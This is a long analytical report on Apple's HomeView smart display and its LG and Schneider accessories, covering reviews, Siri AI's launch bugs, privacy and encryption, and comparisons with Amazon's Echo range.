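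John Ternus, who took over from Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September (MacRumors, *Apple 4Q 2026 Results*, 2026), gave the home a modest place in Apple's message to investors. In the results announcement, he mentioned the new iPhones first and then "a whole new generation of hardware for the home" (Apple, 2026). He also went through the home products on the call with analysts, but the main topics in MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) were the new iPhone Duo, Siri AI and the rising cost of memory chips.

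A price cut like the first HomePod's looks unlikely for HomeView while rising memory prices are making its parts more expensive. Snell reported that Apple had raised prices across its range but was still making less on each sale. Apple expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its products, to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the holiday quarter. Ternus expected memory prices to keep rising after that.

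### Catching up, or protecting the iPhone

Most of the press treated the launch as an attempt to catch up. Patel (2026) wrote in *Apple unveils HomeView as AI fuels new challenge to Amazon and Google* that HomeView strengthened Apple in a market where it had struggled to match those two companies. Reuters described a decade of tinkering without major success. The description is accurate for Apple's products, because Apple had no smart display until November 2026, years after Amazon and Google.

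It is less convincing as an account of what Apple wants. HomeView costs $100 more than Amazon's Echo Show 8 and three times as much as Google's Nest Hub, and Apple sells it in only seven countries. If Apple badly wanted market share, it would probably have charged less, especially after what happened to the $349 HomePod.

Another possibility is that Apple is protecting the iPhone, which brings in half its revenue. Reuters wrote that Apple was trying to fend off both Amazon and newer AI companies such as OpenAI, which plans its own hardware. A family that gets used to managing its calendar and shopping through another company's assistant may have less reason to stay with the iPhone, and many Apple customers already have an Echo at home. HomeView gives families a reason to stay, because each member gets the most from it by owning a recent iPhone or iPad.

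iPhone sales show no sign of such a threat so far. They rose by about 20% in each of the past four quarters, according to Six Colors, even though many iPhone owners also have Echos. But the older Alexa could do much less than the assistants now coming to market, so past sales offer only limited reassurance. The argument that Apple's motive is defensive depends on a guess about how people will use AI, and Apple may well be making the same guess.

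Apple could also be preparing for a time when people use AI through something other than a phone. Fried distinguishes between companies that make familiar devices much smarter, such as Amazon and Google, and those trying to invent new kinds of gadget. OpenAI is in the second group, as is Meta with Charm, a small device for its own assistant. HomeView, like the Echo Show, belongs in the first. The tabletop model reminded Fried of the iMac G4, a desktop computer from 2002.

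The way HomeView works gives the idea some support. It answers general questions for people without a compatible iPhone, and a conversation started on it can continue on a Mac or an Apple Watch. But HomeView still needs a phone or tablet for the personal context that Apple advertises most heavily. Apple would look much more serious about moving beyond the phone if a later HomeView didn't need one.

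Protecting the iPhone fits the price and design better than the other explanations do. If that is Apple's goal, it could be content with a small share of the display market, as long as the buyers were existing Apple customers.

### Sales since November

No research firm appears to have published an estimate of HomeView's sales or shipments by early December, three weeks after it went on sale. Apple's next results will cover the holiday quarter, but they are unlikely to show how well HomeView sold, because Apple doesn't publish unit sales and will combine HomeView's revenue with that of the Apple Watch and AirPods.

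American spending on smart speakers fell 9% in 2024 and another 7% in 2025, according to Circana figures reported by Fried, leaving it about 15% below its 2023 level. Smart displays also did badly but recovered somewhat in 2026, so Apple entered the healthier part of a weak market. When holiday sales estimates arrive, they will mostly reflect purchases by the enthusiasts Gagnon described and by Apple customers who had waited years for a display. Sales in the spring and summer of 2027 will be a better test of whether anyone else wants one.

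## HomeView in use: Siri AI, the iPhone and the first reviews

Reviewers who tried HomeView before it went on sale mostly liked the screen and the sound. They disagreed about Siri AI, and within days of the launch on 13 November some owners complained that it could not reliably set a timer. HomeView relies on nearby iPhones for personal data, some of its apps and some Siri AI features. This reliance makes HomeView more useful to a family with recent iPhones, but it also seems to cause some of the faults.

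### Watch faces and borrowed apps

The 7-inch touchscreen sits in a slab 5.73 inches square and 0.39 inches thick. Snell likened the device to a tiny, square iPad in *HomeView review* (2026). It uses an A18, the chip Apple put in the iPhone 16, according to Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026). Apple says the screen's brightness ranges from 500 nits, enough for a sunlit room, down to 0.3 nits for a bedside table at night. Hackett expected the tabletop model's aluminium base to wear better in a kitchen than the fabric on a HomePod in *With HomeView, Apple Shows How Powerful Its Ecosystem Can Be* (2026).

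The wall version is priced at $299, but Horaczek (2026) pointed out in *Apple HomeView smart home hub review* that the Schneider mounts are sold separately and start at $59.95, which brings the total to about $359. Buyers of the cheapest USB-C mount must also supply their own power adapter. Despite the extra expense, the wall version lacks the base and the speaker hardware inside it.

When nobody is using HomeView, it shows what Apple calls a face, as an Apple Watch does. A face can be a clock, a series of family photos, a live security camera feed or buttons for the lights, and owners swipe between them. The display shows only simple information to someone across the room and adds detail as they approach.

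HomeView uses face recognition to bring up a personal screen for each registered user, with their own apps and widgets. The recognition worked well for the technology journalist Joanna Stern, according to extracts from her video test in Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026). Apple warns on its support pages that HomeView may not recognise people in sunglasses, Gizchina noted.

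Apple's own apps run on HomeView. Some other apps run on the owner's iPhone and appear on HomeView through CarPlay, the system that normally puts iPhone apps on a car's dashboard screen. HomeView displays them and sends taps back to the phone. CarPlay gave Apple a set of apps that developers had already designed for quick glances, so it didn't have to wait for new ones. But these apps aren't available on HomeView when the owner takes the iPhone out of the house.

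### From the front door to the calendar

Apple's description and the testers' experiences suggest roughly what happens when a registered user asks, "Siri, is the front door locked, and when is my next appointment?"

Several Apple devices in a room may hear the word "Siri", but only one should respond, and it tends to be HomeView. One owner, Mario Guzmán, found that HomeView took his requests even when he stood next to his HomePod, according to comments collected in *HomeView Reviews* (Tsai, 2026). HomeView identifies the speaker by matching the face in front of the camera to a registered user.

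Siri AI then needs two pieces of information from different places. The lock's state comes from Apple Home. If HomeView is the home hub, it may already have the lock's latest report, and this part of the answer doesn't require anyone's personal data.

The appointment does need personal data, which Siri AI gets from the speaker's paired iPhone or iPad. The phone has to be nearby. Gizchina reported that Engadget found Siri got worse and fell back on general answers when the iPhone was out of range. The A18 can run Apple Intelligence in a phone, so HomeView probably needs the iPhone more for its data than for its computing power.

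Apple's servers may do part of the work. Since 2024, Apple has run smaller AI models on its devices and sent requests that need a larger model to its own servers, which it says do not keep the data. The newest of these models are based on Google's Gemini technology. A broad question about history is more likely to need a server than a calendar entry is. The Siri app then saves the conversation and uses iCloud to copy it to the user's other Apple devices.

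If the speaker follows up with "unlock it", Siri AI refuses. When HomeView went on sale, people could unlock a door or open a garage only by tapping the screen. Apple told Stern this was for security, because someone outside could otherwise shout a command and get in. Stern objected that HomeView had recognised her face well enough to show her information from her phone, so it should also let her open the garage by voice.

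Her objection is reasonable, but a face shows only who is in front of the camera. If the owner is at the counter and a stranger shouts through the window, HomeView would have to detect that the voice and the face belong to different people. Apple evidently thinks this is possible, because it promised an update in December that would let recognised users unlock doors by voice.

### What people without a recent iPhone miss

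Apple requires a recent iPhone or iPad only for Siri AI, so someone with an older iPhone should still be able to read their calendar on the screen, even though Siri AI cannot answer questions about it.

| Who is speaking | What the screen shows | What Siri AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered user with a recent iPhone or iPad nearby | Own messages, calendar and reminders | General answers, answers from personal context, actions in apps |
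| Registered user with an older iPhone | Own messages, calendar and reminders | General answers and help finding music |
| Guest | Shared photos and music | General answers |

In practice, "recent" means an iPhone 15 Pro or later. The list in MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) leaves out the ordinary iPhone 15, which Apple released at the same time as the Pro. It also leaves out Apple's standard iPad. One extra needs newer hardware still. People can change the pace and expressiveness of Siri's voice, and HomeView adopts their settings, but among the iPhones on sale in June only the iPhone Air and the two 17 Pro models allowed this, according to O'Boyle, in *Is your Apple device getting Siri AI soon?*

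*Siri AI Supported Devices* (Shein, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that more than half of all iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence. The share is probably lower among HomeView buyers, since people who pay $299 for a new kind of Apple device are likely to have newer phones. The overall share has probably also fallen since June, because Apple has sold many iPhones since then. But Apple designed HomeView for a whole family, and children and grandparents often have hand-me-down phones. In a family of four with one recent iPhone, Siri AI would have access to only one person's appointments.

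A household with no iPhones would lose far more. TechRadar's *I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days* lists the need for an iPhone during setup as a drawback, so an Android family would have to borrow one. Afterward they would have no iPhone widgets or CarPlay apps, and little use for FaceTime, Messages or Find My, Apple's service for locating people and devices. They would still have music, general answers and control of their accessories, all of which an Echo Show offers at a lower price.

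Other features depend on Apple's services. The photo display uses iCloud Photos, and relatives elsewhere can add pictures to a shared album. Siri AI can find a user's playlists in Apple Music. In *Apple HomeView review*, Wilmot (2026) also liked Intercom, which sends spoken messages between Apple devices in different rooms. A family that already uses these services gets them in the kitchen with little effort.

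After a week with a HomeView on the kitchen counter, Horaczek wrote that it is an easy addition for people committed to Apple products, but that anyone whose cameras, locks or sensors don't work with Apple Home should plan for replacements before buying. Stern had instead connected a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, to her router so that Siri could control her Ring and Nest devices, though few buyers are likely to do that.

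The new Apple TV 4K also had Siri AI from 13 November, and owners of the previous model get it with a software update, tvOS 27.2, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home*. Guzmán's HomePod was still running the older Siri in mid-November. A home can therefore contain two versions of Siri with different abilities, and residents can't always choose which one answers.

### The reviews of 12 November

Snell had spent years with Google and Amazon displays in his kitchen. He found them slow, disliked their screens and was tired of the marketing messages on Amazon's. He had long since sent back his Echo Show, and after a week with HomeView he moved the Google display to his recycling pile and decided to keep Apple's. He praised its screen and quick responses and said it fitted in with the rest of his home.

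He was less impressed with it as a control panel. On the face that holds buttons for home accessories, he could turn a dimmable light on only at full brightness. To dim it, he had to open the Home app, find the light and swipe up or down. HomeView showed widgets from his iPhone, but only small square ones. On some faces he could delete a clock but not put it back. These faults are small, and Apple could fix them all with software. The lack of a dimmer on that face matters most, because dimming lights is a basic job for a home hub and people do it every evening.

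In *Jason Snell's HomeView Review*, Gruber (2026) also admired the hardware. He had little time for testing, so he used HomeView as a casual buyer might. He plugged it in and registered his wife and son, and the family spent a week wondering what to do with it. The software seemed to him to be assembled from parts of Apple's other systems. For example, people can select text on a web page but can't copy or share it.

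Tom's Guide's *Apple HomeView review* was the least favourable of the major reviews. Mike Prospero tested HomeView for a week alongside an Amazon display and kept finding features missing. He liked the build, the music and the personalised screens, but he found that HomeView had fewer streaming apps and was less customisable, and that Siri was less capable than Alexa+. He also noted that HomeView has no physical button to turn off the camera or microphones, so users who want them off have to trust the software or unplug the device.

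Jacob Krol of TechRadar came to nearly the opposite conclusion after eight days with two HomeViews. He called the device a strong start and found Siri AI useful, although it was slow to answer some requests and he wanted more apps from other companies. Wilmot gave HomeView a Platinum Award from the magazine T3 and did not list Siri AI among the device's drawbacks. Steele's *Apple HomeView review* (2026) for Engadget found the device convenient for various household tasks. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView review* (2026) is more cautious, praising the device's potential but not recommending it to everyone.

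The reviewers probably disagree mainly because they compared HomeView with different displays. Snell compared it with displays he had owned for years, so his review is good evidence that HomeView improves on the older displays in many kitchens. Prospero had an Amazon display running beside it and judged Siri against Alexa+, which makes that review more useful for judging HomeView against what Amazon sells now. Commercial interest doesn't explain the split, because Tom's Guide, TechRadar and T3 all belong to the publisher Future, and all three may earn a commission when readers buy through their links.

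Reviewers also disagreed about how much HomeView should do. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who covers the smart home for The Verge, thought its simplicity might put off the keenest hobbyists, but she tested it and found it powerful enough to run her own smart home. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple HomeView Review Roundup*, considered this the highest praise in any of the reviews, and Snell (2026), in *HomeView is simple, and that’s a good thing*, endorsed her overall view. A columnist in Six Colors' *HomeView doesn’t need to be another app dispenser* (2026) hoped Apple would keep tight control over which apps it allows. The app developer Christian Selig wanted a more open device that he could write his own software for.

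Limiting the number of apps makes sense for a screen that six people share, some of them children. Sharing is a weaker excuse for the missing streaming apps, since many people want to watch something while they cook.

### Timers, a garage door and ten times forty

Stern, who put HomeView at the centre of her household for a week, gave the most detailed account of Siri AI's failures. When she asked it to open the garage, it told her to use the Home app, even though HomeView has that app. When she pointed out that it could see her face, it replied that it had no camera. It took three minutes to answer her young son's question, "What's 10 times 40?" Sometimes her other Apple devices answered instead, and at one point her iPhone and HomeView began responding to each other. She compared Siri's reliability on HomeView to that of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though she found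 Siri AI useful for some things on her iPhone.

Gizchina reported on a separate test in which Tom's Guide compared Siri with Alexa+ and Gemini. When asked about an Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome, Siri gave a list of Christmas films. The film is presumably *Roman Holiday*, and the word "holiday" in the title may explain the mistake. Siri also gave shorter answers than its rivals and could not finish some of the tasks.

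Owners had trouble with simpler requests. In a MacRumors forum thread of more than a hundred posts, several people wrote that HomeView would not set timers or alarms and prompted them to update its software, even though it was up to date. Another poster said a senior adviser at Apple support had told them that restarting the paired iPhone cleared the problem. *Apple's buggy HomeView launch is making Google Home look good* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when some users asked HomeView for music, it played on their iPhone instead.

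A timer needs no personal data, so the state of someone's iPhone shouldn't affect it. But restarting the phone helped, which suggests that HomeView involves the phone even in some requests it could handle alone. If so, Apple could make HomeView more reliable by letting it handle timers and alarms by itself, as a HomePod does.

Several early users found Siri AI slower or less dependable than the Siri it replaced. Tsai quotes Guzmán, who set timers while cooking and found HomeView noticeably slower than his HomePod. Dan Moren of Six Colors decided after a day that he wouldn't trust HomeView with anything else until it got better at everything his HomePod mini already did. Kirk McElhearn, another technology writer, turned Siri AI off because half the time it did nothing. Hardly any of these accounts include measurements, and Stern's three minutes was surely an extreme case. But Snell found that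 HomeView itself responded quickly, so the delays probably come from Siri AI and its connections rather than the device.

Keverenge quotes an owner who returned a HomeView because it repeatedly failed during setup and Apple's support staff could not fix it. Tom Warren, a colleague of Pattison Tuohy at The Verge, was ready to return his after a few days and thought it felt like beta software, which companies release unfinished for testing.

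These posts don't show how many HomeViews have faults or how many buyers returned them. People whose timers work have little reason to join a forum discussion about broken timers. The professional reviews are better evidence, because the reviewers received their HomeViews before anyone knew of a problem. Snell, Krol, Prospero and Stern all found Siri AI slow, unreliable or less capable than its main rival, so its weakness is probably common. None of the four singled out the kind of setup failure that led to returns, so such failures may be much rarer.

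### Two updates in three weeks

Apple released the first software update, version 27.2.1, on 18 November. It fixed three bugs, according to the release notes quoted by Tsai (2026) in *homeOS 27.2.1*. In the first, setting up a shared photo album could stop HomeView from downloading the software it needs for Siri. The second could make Siri requests fail if the paired iPhone or iPad was running a beta of the next system update, 27.3. The third could remove HomeView from the owner's home setup when they connected another hub.

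The notes do not mention timers, but the failed download might still account for some of those complaints, since HomeView was asking for an update people could not find. The beta bug calls for some caution about the early reports. Technology writers and forum regulars are much more likely than other people to install test software on their phones, so they may have run into more failures than an ordinary family would. The third bug affected people who already own an Apple TV or a HomePod, the buyers Apple most wants.

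AppleInsider's *HomeView 27.2.2 arrives as the smart home device's second update* (2026) reports that version 27.2.2 followed on 2 December. Caruana (2026), in *HomeView 27.2.2*, took the second set of bug fixes in three weeks as a sign of a rough launch. New devices often need early fixes, so the number of updates alone is weak evidence of that. The bugs themselves are stronger evidence, because two of the first three could stop Siri from working at all.

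Caruana described 27.2.2 as a bug-fix release, which suggests that owners still could not unlock their doors by voice in early December. Apple has said the update that adds voice unlocking will also stop Siri AI from wrongly saying that HomeView has no camera.

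## Apple's doorbell, lock and thermostat

HomeView can show who is at the front door only if the household has a doorbell or camera that works with Apple Home. Apple doesn't make one, but it worked with LG and Schneider Electric on nine accessories, which it calls Apple Home Collection: a video doorbell, three other cameras, a lock, two thermostats and two temperature sensors. Each carries its manufacturer's name.

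### Prices and dates

Apple said the range would go on sale from December 2026, with some accessories following in early 2027. Nam (2026) reported in *LG Electronics emerges as Apple's home AI ally* that all seven LG devices were due by the end of 2026, so the later accessories are probably Schneider's. The prices and countries below come from *Apple Teams Up with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric* (Voorhees, 2026).

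| Accessory | US price | Countries | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG Video Doorbell | $249.95 | US, Canada, UK | By end of 2026 |
| LG Floodlight Cam | $399.95 | US, Canada, UK | By end of 2026 |
| LG Outdoor Cam | $299.95 | US, Canada, UK | By end of 2026 |
| LG Indoor Cam | $199.95 | US, Canada, UK | By end of 2026 |
| LG Smart Deadbolt Lock | $349.95 | US, Canada | By end of 2026 |
| LG Smart Thermostat | $199.95 | US, Canada | By end of 2026 |
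| LG Temperature Sensor | $39.95 | US, Canada | By end of 2026 |
| Schneider Home Smart Thermostat | $199.95 | US, Canada | December 2026 or early 2027 |
| Schneider Home Room Sensor | $39.95 | US, Canada | December 2026 or early 2027 |

By 5 December, Apple was taking orders for LG's thermostat, temperature sensor and floodlight camera (Levytam, 2026, *Three More Apple Home Collection Accessories Now Available to Order*).

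Apple's doorbell, lock and thermostat cost about $800 together, or $1,100 with a HomeView. Buyers in the United States can pay ADT, a home-security company, to install them. Apple sells the HomeView in seven countries but has announced the other devices for only three of them, so HomeView owners in Australia, India, New Zealand and Singapore will need other brands.

### One tap to set up

To add an accessory to a smart home, the owner usually scans a code printed on the device, the phone and the accessory agree on encryption keys, and the phone passes on the Wi-Fi password. Many manufacturers then require their own app and an account. Apple says setting up one of the new accessories starts with a single tap with an iPhone and requires no other app or account. The accessory still needs the keys and the network details, so the tap presumably replaces scanning the code and starts the remaining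 steps automatically.

Owners control the accessories from the Home app or through Siri, although HomeView launched without voice unlocking. Live video from the cameras appears on an iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV 4K or HomeView, and the doorbell's chime plays through HomeView and HomePods.

### What the cameras record

All four cameras record at up to 2.5K resolution, which is sharper than full HD. The doorbell has a second, full-HD camera at the bottom to show packages on the step. The floodlight camera turns on its two lights when it detects motion. Both the floodlight and outdoor cameras can film in colour in low light.

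LG's indoor camera has the most unusual design. It tilts up when someone checks on the home from elsewhere and tilts down to stop monitoring as soon as the first member of the household returns. Residents can see at a glance whether it is monitoring, and can also tilt it by hand. The automatic tilt depends on Apple Home detecting who has come back. If Apple Home uses people's phones to do this, a child who comes home without one could still be on camera.

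The camera system can distinguish people, familiar faces, pets, vehicles and packages, so when a courier leaves a parcel, the owner's alert can mention a package instead of just movement. In HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's recording service, the home hub has traditionally done this analysis inside the house. The system then encrypts the clip and uploads it to iCloud, where the owner can watch it for ten days. Apple calls this "event video", meaning clips of detected activity rather than a continuous recording.

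If the Wi-Fi fails, the camera keeps recording to its internal storage. Apple also says it has changed how the system captures and stores footage so that it doesn't lose detected events during an outage. This should help against a burglar who jams the Wi-Fi or unplugs the router, but a burglar who steals the camera may also take any clips it hasn't yet uploaded. A power cut would probably stop the recording, since LG describes the doorbell as wired and the indoor and outdoor models as plug-in.

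### Which iCloud+ plan a camera needs

Saving video to iCloud requires a home hub and a supported iCloud+ plan. Aqara, an accessory maker, listed the same requirements for its G4 doorbell in 2023, so Apple has not relaxed them for the new range. The G4 could also save video to a memory card or network drive that the owner supplied.

In 2025, Apple's cheapest iCloud+ plan cost $0.99 a month in the United States and covered one camera. The $2.99 plan covered up to five, and the $9.99 plan had no limit. If those terms still apply, a year of video costs about $12 for one doorbell and about $36 for all four LG cameras. Many iPhone owners already pay for one of these plans to store their photos, so adding a camera may not raise their monthly bill.

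Basic alerts for people and packages require no plan beyond the one for video storage. Apple Intelligence adds written descriptions of clips and lets owners search footage with phrases such as "a man in a red jacket", but only on "eligible" iCloud+ plans. That wording implies that at least one plan, most likely the cheapest, lacks these features. Someone buying a $249.95 doorbell for its AI search should first check which plans are eligible.

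The doorbell costs $249.95, either thermostat costs $199.95, and a year of video from one camera costs about $12 at 2025 prices. With one thermostat, the total for the first year is about $462, excluding the hub. Nearly all of that is hardware, so a rival with cheaper devices and a more expensive subscription could take several years to cost as much.

### How the lock recognises its owner

LG's deadbolt can unlock as its owner walks up, while the phone stays in a pocket. It uses ultra-wideband, a radio system that sends very short pulses and measures how long they take to travel. One device sends a pulse and the other replies after a known delay. Subtracting that delay from the total time leaves the time the signal spent in the air:

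distance = speed of light × (total time − reply delay) ÷ 2

At three metres, the signal takes about 10 billionths of a second each way. An error of one billionth of a second in the round-trip time would change the measured distance by only about 15 centimetres. Repeated measurements show whether the phone is getting closer. The lock also checks the home key, a digital key stored on the owner's iPhone or Apple Watch, so another person's phone at the same distance won't open the door.

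Bluetooth can also detect a nearby phone, but it usually estimates distance from signal strength, which a wall or a human body can reduce. It is also easier to fool. Car thieves have used pairs of radios to relay signals between a car and a key inside the owner's house, making the key seem to be beside the car. Ultra-wideband makes this much harder because relaying the signal adds travel time, which makes the key appear farther away.

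Owners who don't want the door to unlock automatically can tap the lock with an iPhone or Apple Watch, enter a PIN on the keypad, or use a physical key in a hidden slot. A PIN suits a cleaner or a child without a phone, and the key should still work if the electronics fail. Each alternative also gives an intruder another way to try to get in, such as by watching someone enter the PIN. Sensors in the lock detect tampering and warn the owner if the door is open while the bolt is in the locked position.

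None of this was new to Apple Home. According to 9to5Mac, Aqara's U400 was the first lock to combine a home key with ultra-wideband. LG's version gives buyers another brand to choose from, and Apple recommends it.

### Two thermostats at the same price

LG's round thermostat and Schneider's square one each cost $199.95. Both work with $39.95 sensors that measure temperature and humidity in other rooms, according to *Apple targets Google Nest in major smart home expansion* (McNeal, 2026). In its announcement, Apple says buyers can choose the one that fits "their home's broader energy ecosystem" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Home Collection*). This probably means choosing the brand that made the household's other equipment. LG sells air conditioners and heat pumps, while Schneider sells electrical panels and car chargers. A household with no equipment from either company has little reason besides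 shape to prefer one thermostat.

A feature called Adaptive Temperature adjusts heating and cooling according to whether anyone is home, and can also follow the sleep schedule on the owner's iPhone. Aqara had this feature first too, in its W200 thermostat, 9to5Mac reported.

In the United States, the system can also move some heating and cooling to hours when electricity is cleaner. It might cool the house in the early afternoon, when solar power is plentiful, and let the temperature rise slightly in the evening. Lewis (2026) reported in *Apple and Schneider’s new smart thermostat could help cut your electric bill* that Schneider's model can also shift use to cheaper hours. Shifting use saves money only if the household's electricity price varies by time of day. On a flat rate, any saving has to come from heating and cooling less, mostly while everyone is out, so a family with someone at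 home all day would gain least.

### What encryption protects

Reuters noted worries about hackers, which Apple addresses mainly with end-to-end encryption. This prevents LG, Schneider and Apple itself from reading the data in the Home app. The keys are on the family's own devices and Apple's servers hold only encrypted files, so neither a hacker nor an Apple employee who copied video clips from the servers could watch them.

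Encryption cannot protect video before the system encrypts it or after someone opens it. The camera first handles unencrypted video, so a flaw in its software could expose the room. Anyone with a household member's unlocked iPhone can watch the clips, as can a former partner whom nobody has removed from the Home app. Hands-free unlocking carries a similar risk, because a thief with the owner's phone may be able to walk straight in until the owner reports it lost.

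Software needs unencrypted video to write the AI descriptions, so it must run either on the family's devices or on servers that briefly have access to that video. Apple says its AI servers don't keep users' data, but this is a promise about how it runs them and doesn't mean that Apple is technically unable to see the video.

Nam's account of the range also seems to conflict with Apple's. He reported that the LG devices work with both Apple's smart-home system and LG's own, ThinQ, and that they automatically store their usage history in the cloud as personalised data. Apple's promise covers data in Apple Home. Both accounts could be accurate if owners who also connect a device to ThinQ send LG information that Apple's encryption doesn't cover. Owners who want to keep their data from LG could therefore use only the Home app.

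Many attacks on cameras don't involve breaking encryption. In late 2025, South Korean police said they had arrested four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 cameras, many of them in private homes. Police said the hackers had exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises camera owners to change default passwords, install updates and turn off remote viewing if they don't need it. British law has banned shared default passwords on new connected devices since April 2024, and it also requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

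Apple's range should do well against the kind of attack the Korean police described, because owners don't need a separate camera account with its own password. The main risk is then to the Apple account, which normally requires a code from a second device as well as a password. That is better protection than many camera accounts have had, but someone who tricks an owner into giving up both the password and the code could reach the cameras, the lock and the family's photos together. Buyers also depend on LG and Schneider to fix security flaws in the devices quickly and to keep doing so for years, because a lock can easily stay on a door for a decade, much longer than most people keep a phone.

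### Other brands, Alexa and Google Home

HomeView also controls accessories from other manufacturers. Apple says thousands already work with Apple Home, directly or through Matter, and its list of compatible thermostats includes models from ecobee, Honeywell, Netatmo, Hive and Lennox. TechRadar's *Apple Home is getting a new doorbell, cameras, and smart lock* confirms that Apple will keep certifying other companies' products. Households with Amazon's Ring or Google's Nest cameras may need a workaround like Stern's.

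It is unclear whether the new accessories work with Alexa or Google Home. Five days before the launch, Wallace (2026) reported in *Apple's smart home plan sounds bigger and bolder than you might think* on a setup process exclusive to HomeKit, which he thought could make the products friendlier to ordinary buyers. But if the LG devices also work with ThinQ, as Nam reported, they can't be entirely closed to other systems. Matter could let Alexa or Google Home control basic functions of the lock and thermostats if the manufacturers support it. Buyers who plan to keep an Echo can check for the Matter logo and an explicit mention of Alexa before spending $350 on the lock.

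Compatibility also affects how easily a household could later leave Apple. Counterpoint Research's *Smart Home* (2025) argues that home devices combined with Apple Intelligence could become the "ultimate lock-in", and that security cameras fit well with Apple's existing products. Counterpoint added that much depended on the success of Apple Intelligence. The door lock may do more than the AI to keep customers with Apple. A family member who switches to an Android phone loses the home key and has to use the PIN or the physical key, whether or not Siri improves.

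### What Apple gains from LG, and what it risks

Nam reported that Apple and LG developed the LG devices together from the planning stage. LG has experience with home appliances that Apple lacks, and it gains access to the owners of more than 2.5 billion active Apple devices. LG's sister companies already supply iPhone screens, camera modules and batteries.

The division of labour favours Apple in some ways. *Gurman Strikes Again* (Gruber, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporting that LG handles manufacturing and product support. Apple can therefore sell locks and cameras without building factories or training staff to repair them, and an owner whose lock fails will see LG's name on it. Apple has made similar arrangements before with Logitech, which makes keyboards and a stylus for the iPad, and with Belkin, another long-standing partner.

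An earlier project with LG went less well. After Apple stopped selling its own computer displays, it worked with LG on the UltraFine 5K. Gruber said it was for a while the best external display for a Mac, but that it was unreliable and had a poor stand. A faulty front-door lock would be harder to put up with than a flickering screen.

Gruber worried more about trust. LG had just faced a scandal over televisions that, he wrote, listened to sound in the room even on standby and tracked what people watched. He found it awkward for Apple to choose LG for cameras and locks, which people need to trust more than almost any other product. Apple's encryption partly addresses this concern, since LG's servers should not receive readable video from Apple Home. The remaining risk depends on the camera's own software, which handles the picture before it is encrypted. If Apple wrote or thoroughly checked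 that software, LG's record with televisions matters much less. Ben Wood's view that the collaboration went deep is encouraging, but he was describing design and engineering, not a security audit.

A security failure would hurt Apple even though the product carries LG's name, because Apple sells and recommends the range and promises that the data will stay private.

### Will beginners pay more?

Lovejoy (2026), in *Why the Apple Home Collection will accelerate smart home adoption*, described comments from enthusiasts asking why anyone would pay significantly more for devices that seemed to offer no added benefit. He attributed this reaction to a bubble effect, since many of the people objecting, like Lovejoy himself, had used smart-home technology for more than a decade and could forget how different they were from everyone else.

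An experienced owner can compare Aqara's lock with LG's and knows which accessories work with which hub, but a beginner may look at thousands of compatible products and buy none. Matthew Costello, the Apple vice president responsible for hardware engineering, said the range makes it easy to choose "with confidence". A short list of recommended devices in an Apple Store, with an installer available, could be worth paying for even if every feature exists elsewhere.

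Beginners have the most to buy. An enthusiast with an Apple TV and a working thermostat can add one $199.95 camera, while a family starting from nothing also needs a hub and could spend $1,100 on a modest set. An easier setup won't persuade people who don't want a smart lock, and tenants often can't change their lock or thermostat.

Apple's reputation for simplicity did little to sell the HomePod. The new accessories have one advantage over a speaker, because a doorbell that records a parcel theft solves a problem people already have. The range could well speed up purchases by iPhone owners who were already considering a doorbell or a lock. Lovejoy's broader prediction would require many first-time buyers, which seems unlikely at these prices.

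## Amazon: Echo Show, Alexa+ and Ring

At 2025 list prices, a basic Ring doorbell and Amazon's thermostat cost about $180 together, compared with $450 for a doorbell and thermostat from Apple's new range. Amazon has sold home devices cheaply for more than a decade because it expects their owners to spend money with it later. It won most of the American market this way, but at a cost of billions of dollars.

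### A speaker instead of a phone

Amazon had no successful phone to put an assistant on, so a speaker was the obvious alternative. Its Fire Phone failed in 2014, the year the first Echo came out, and SlashGear's *Echo Show 8 Vs. Echo Hub* notes that most smartphones still don't have Alexa built in. SlashGear considers the Echo range, which tends to cost less than its rivals, a major reason enthusiasts choose Alexa.

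Amazon was also early with screens. In 2017 Phil Schiller, then Apple's marketing chief, said in an interview that screens would remain very important even as voice assistants improved. Fortune (2017) reported that some observers took this as a hint that Apple was working on a home hub with a display. Amazon announced the first Echo Show soon after the interview, and Apple took another nine years to sell a home display of its own.

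In 2018 Amazon bought the doorbell maker Ring, in a deal that press reports valued at about $1 billion. Ring gave people a practical reason to own an Echo Show, which can display who is at the door. It also makes switching to HomeView harder, because HomeView supports Ring cameras only with a workaround.

### What Amazon earns from an Echo

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2012 that the company wanted to make money when people used its devices, not when they bought them. For years this strategy didn't work well with Alexa. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Many owners used their Echos mainly for free services such as timers and weather forecasts.

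Amazon justified some of these losses internally with a measure called "downstream impact", the *Journal* reported, which credited a device with money that its buyers later spent elsewhere at Amazon. An Echo might lead someone to join Prime, Amazon's paid membership for faster delivery and video, or to order more from the shop, but some Echo buyers would have done so anyway.

Amazon also makes money from advertising. Its advertising sales rose 11% to $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is more than twice Apple's combined sales of watches, earphones and home devices in the same three months. Echo screens probably account for only a small part of Amazon's advertising sales, since advertisers mostly pay to appear in its shop and on its video service. Ring's income is easier to trace to the hardware,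 because customers pay a subscription to keep their recordings.

Amazon's devices have become more expensive. An Echo Dot cost $50 in 2019, and the model Amazon released in October 2026 costs $99.99. The current Echo Show 8 was $179.99 when Amazon announced it in September 2025, but The Straits Times gave its price as $199.99 on the day Apple unveiled HomeView. Jitesh Ubrani, an analyst at the research firm IDC, wrote in Android Central's *How Google and Amazon are making your smart home truly intelligent* that he expected average prices to rise because the best new features need more capable hardware. More expensive memory chips probably contributed too. Amazon now seems less willing to lose money on each sale.

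### Does Alexa make people spend more?

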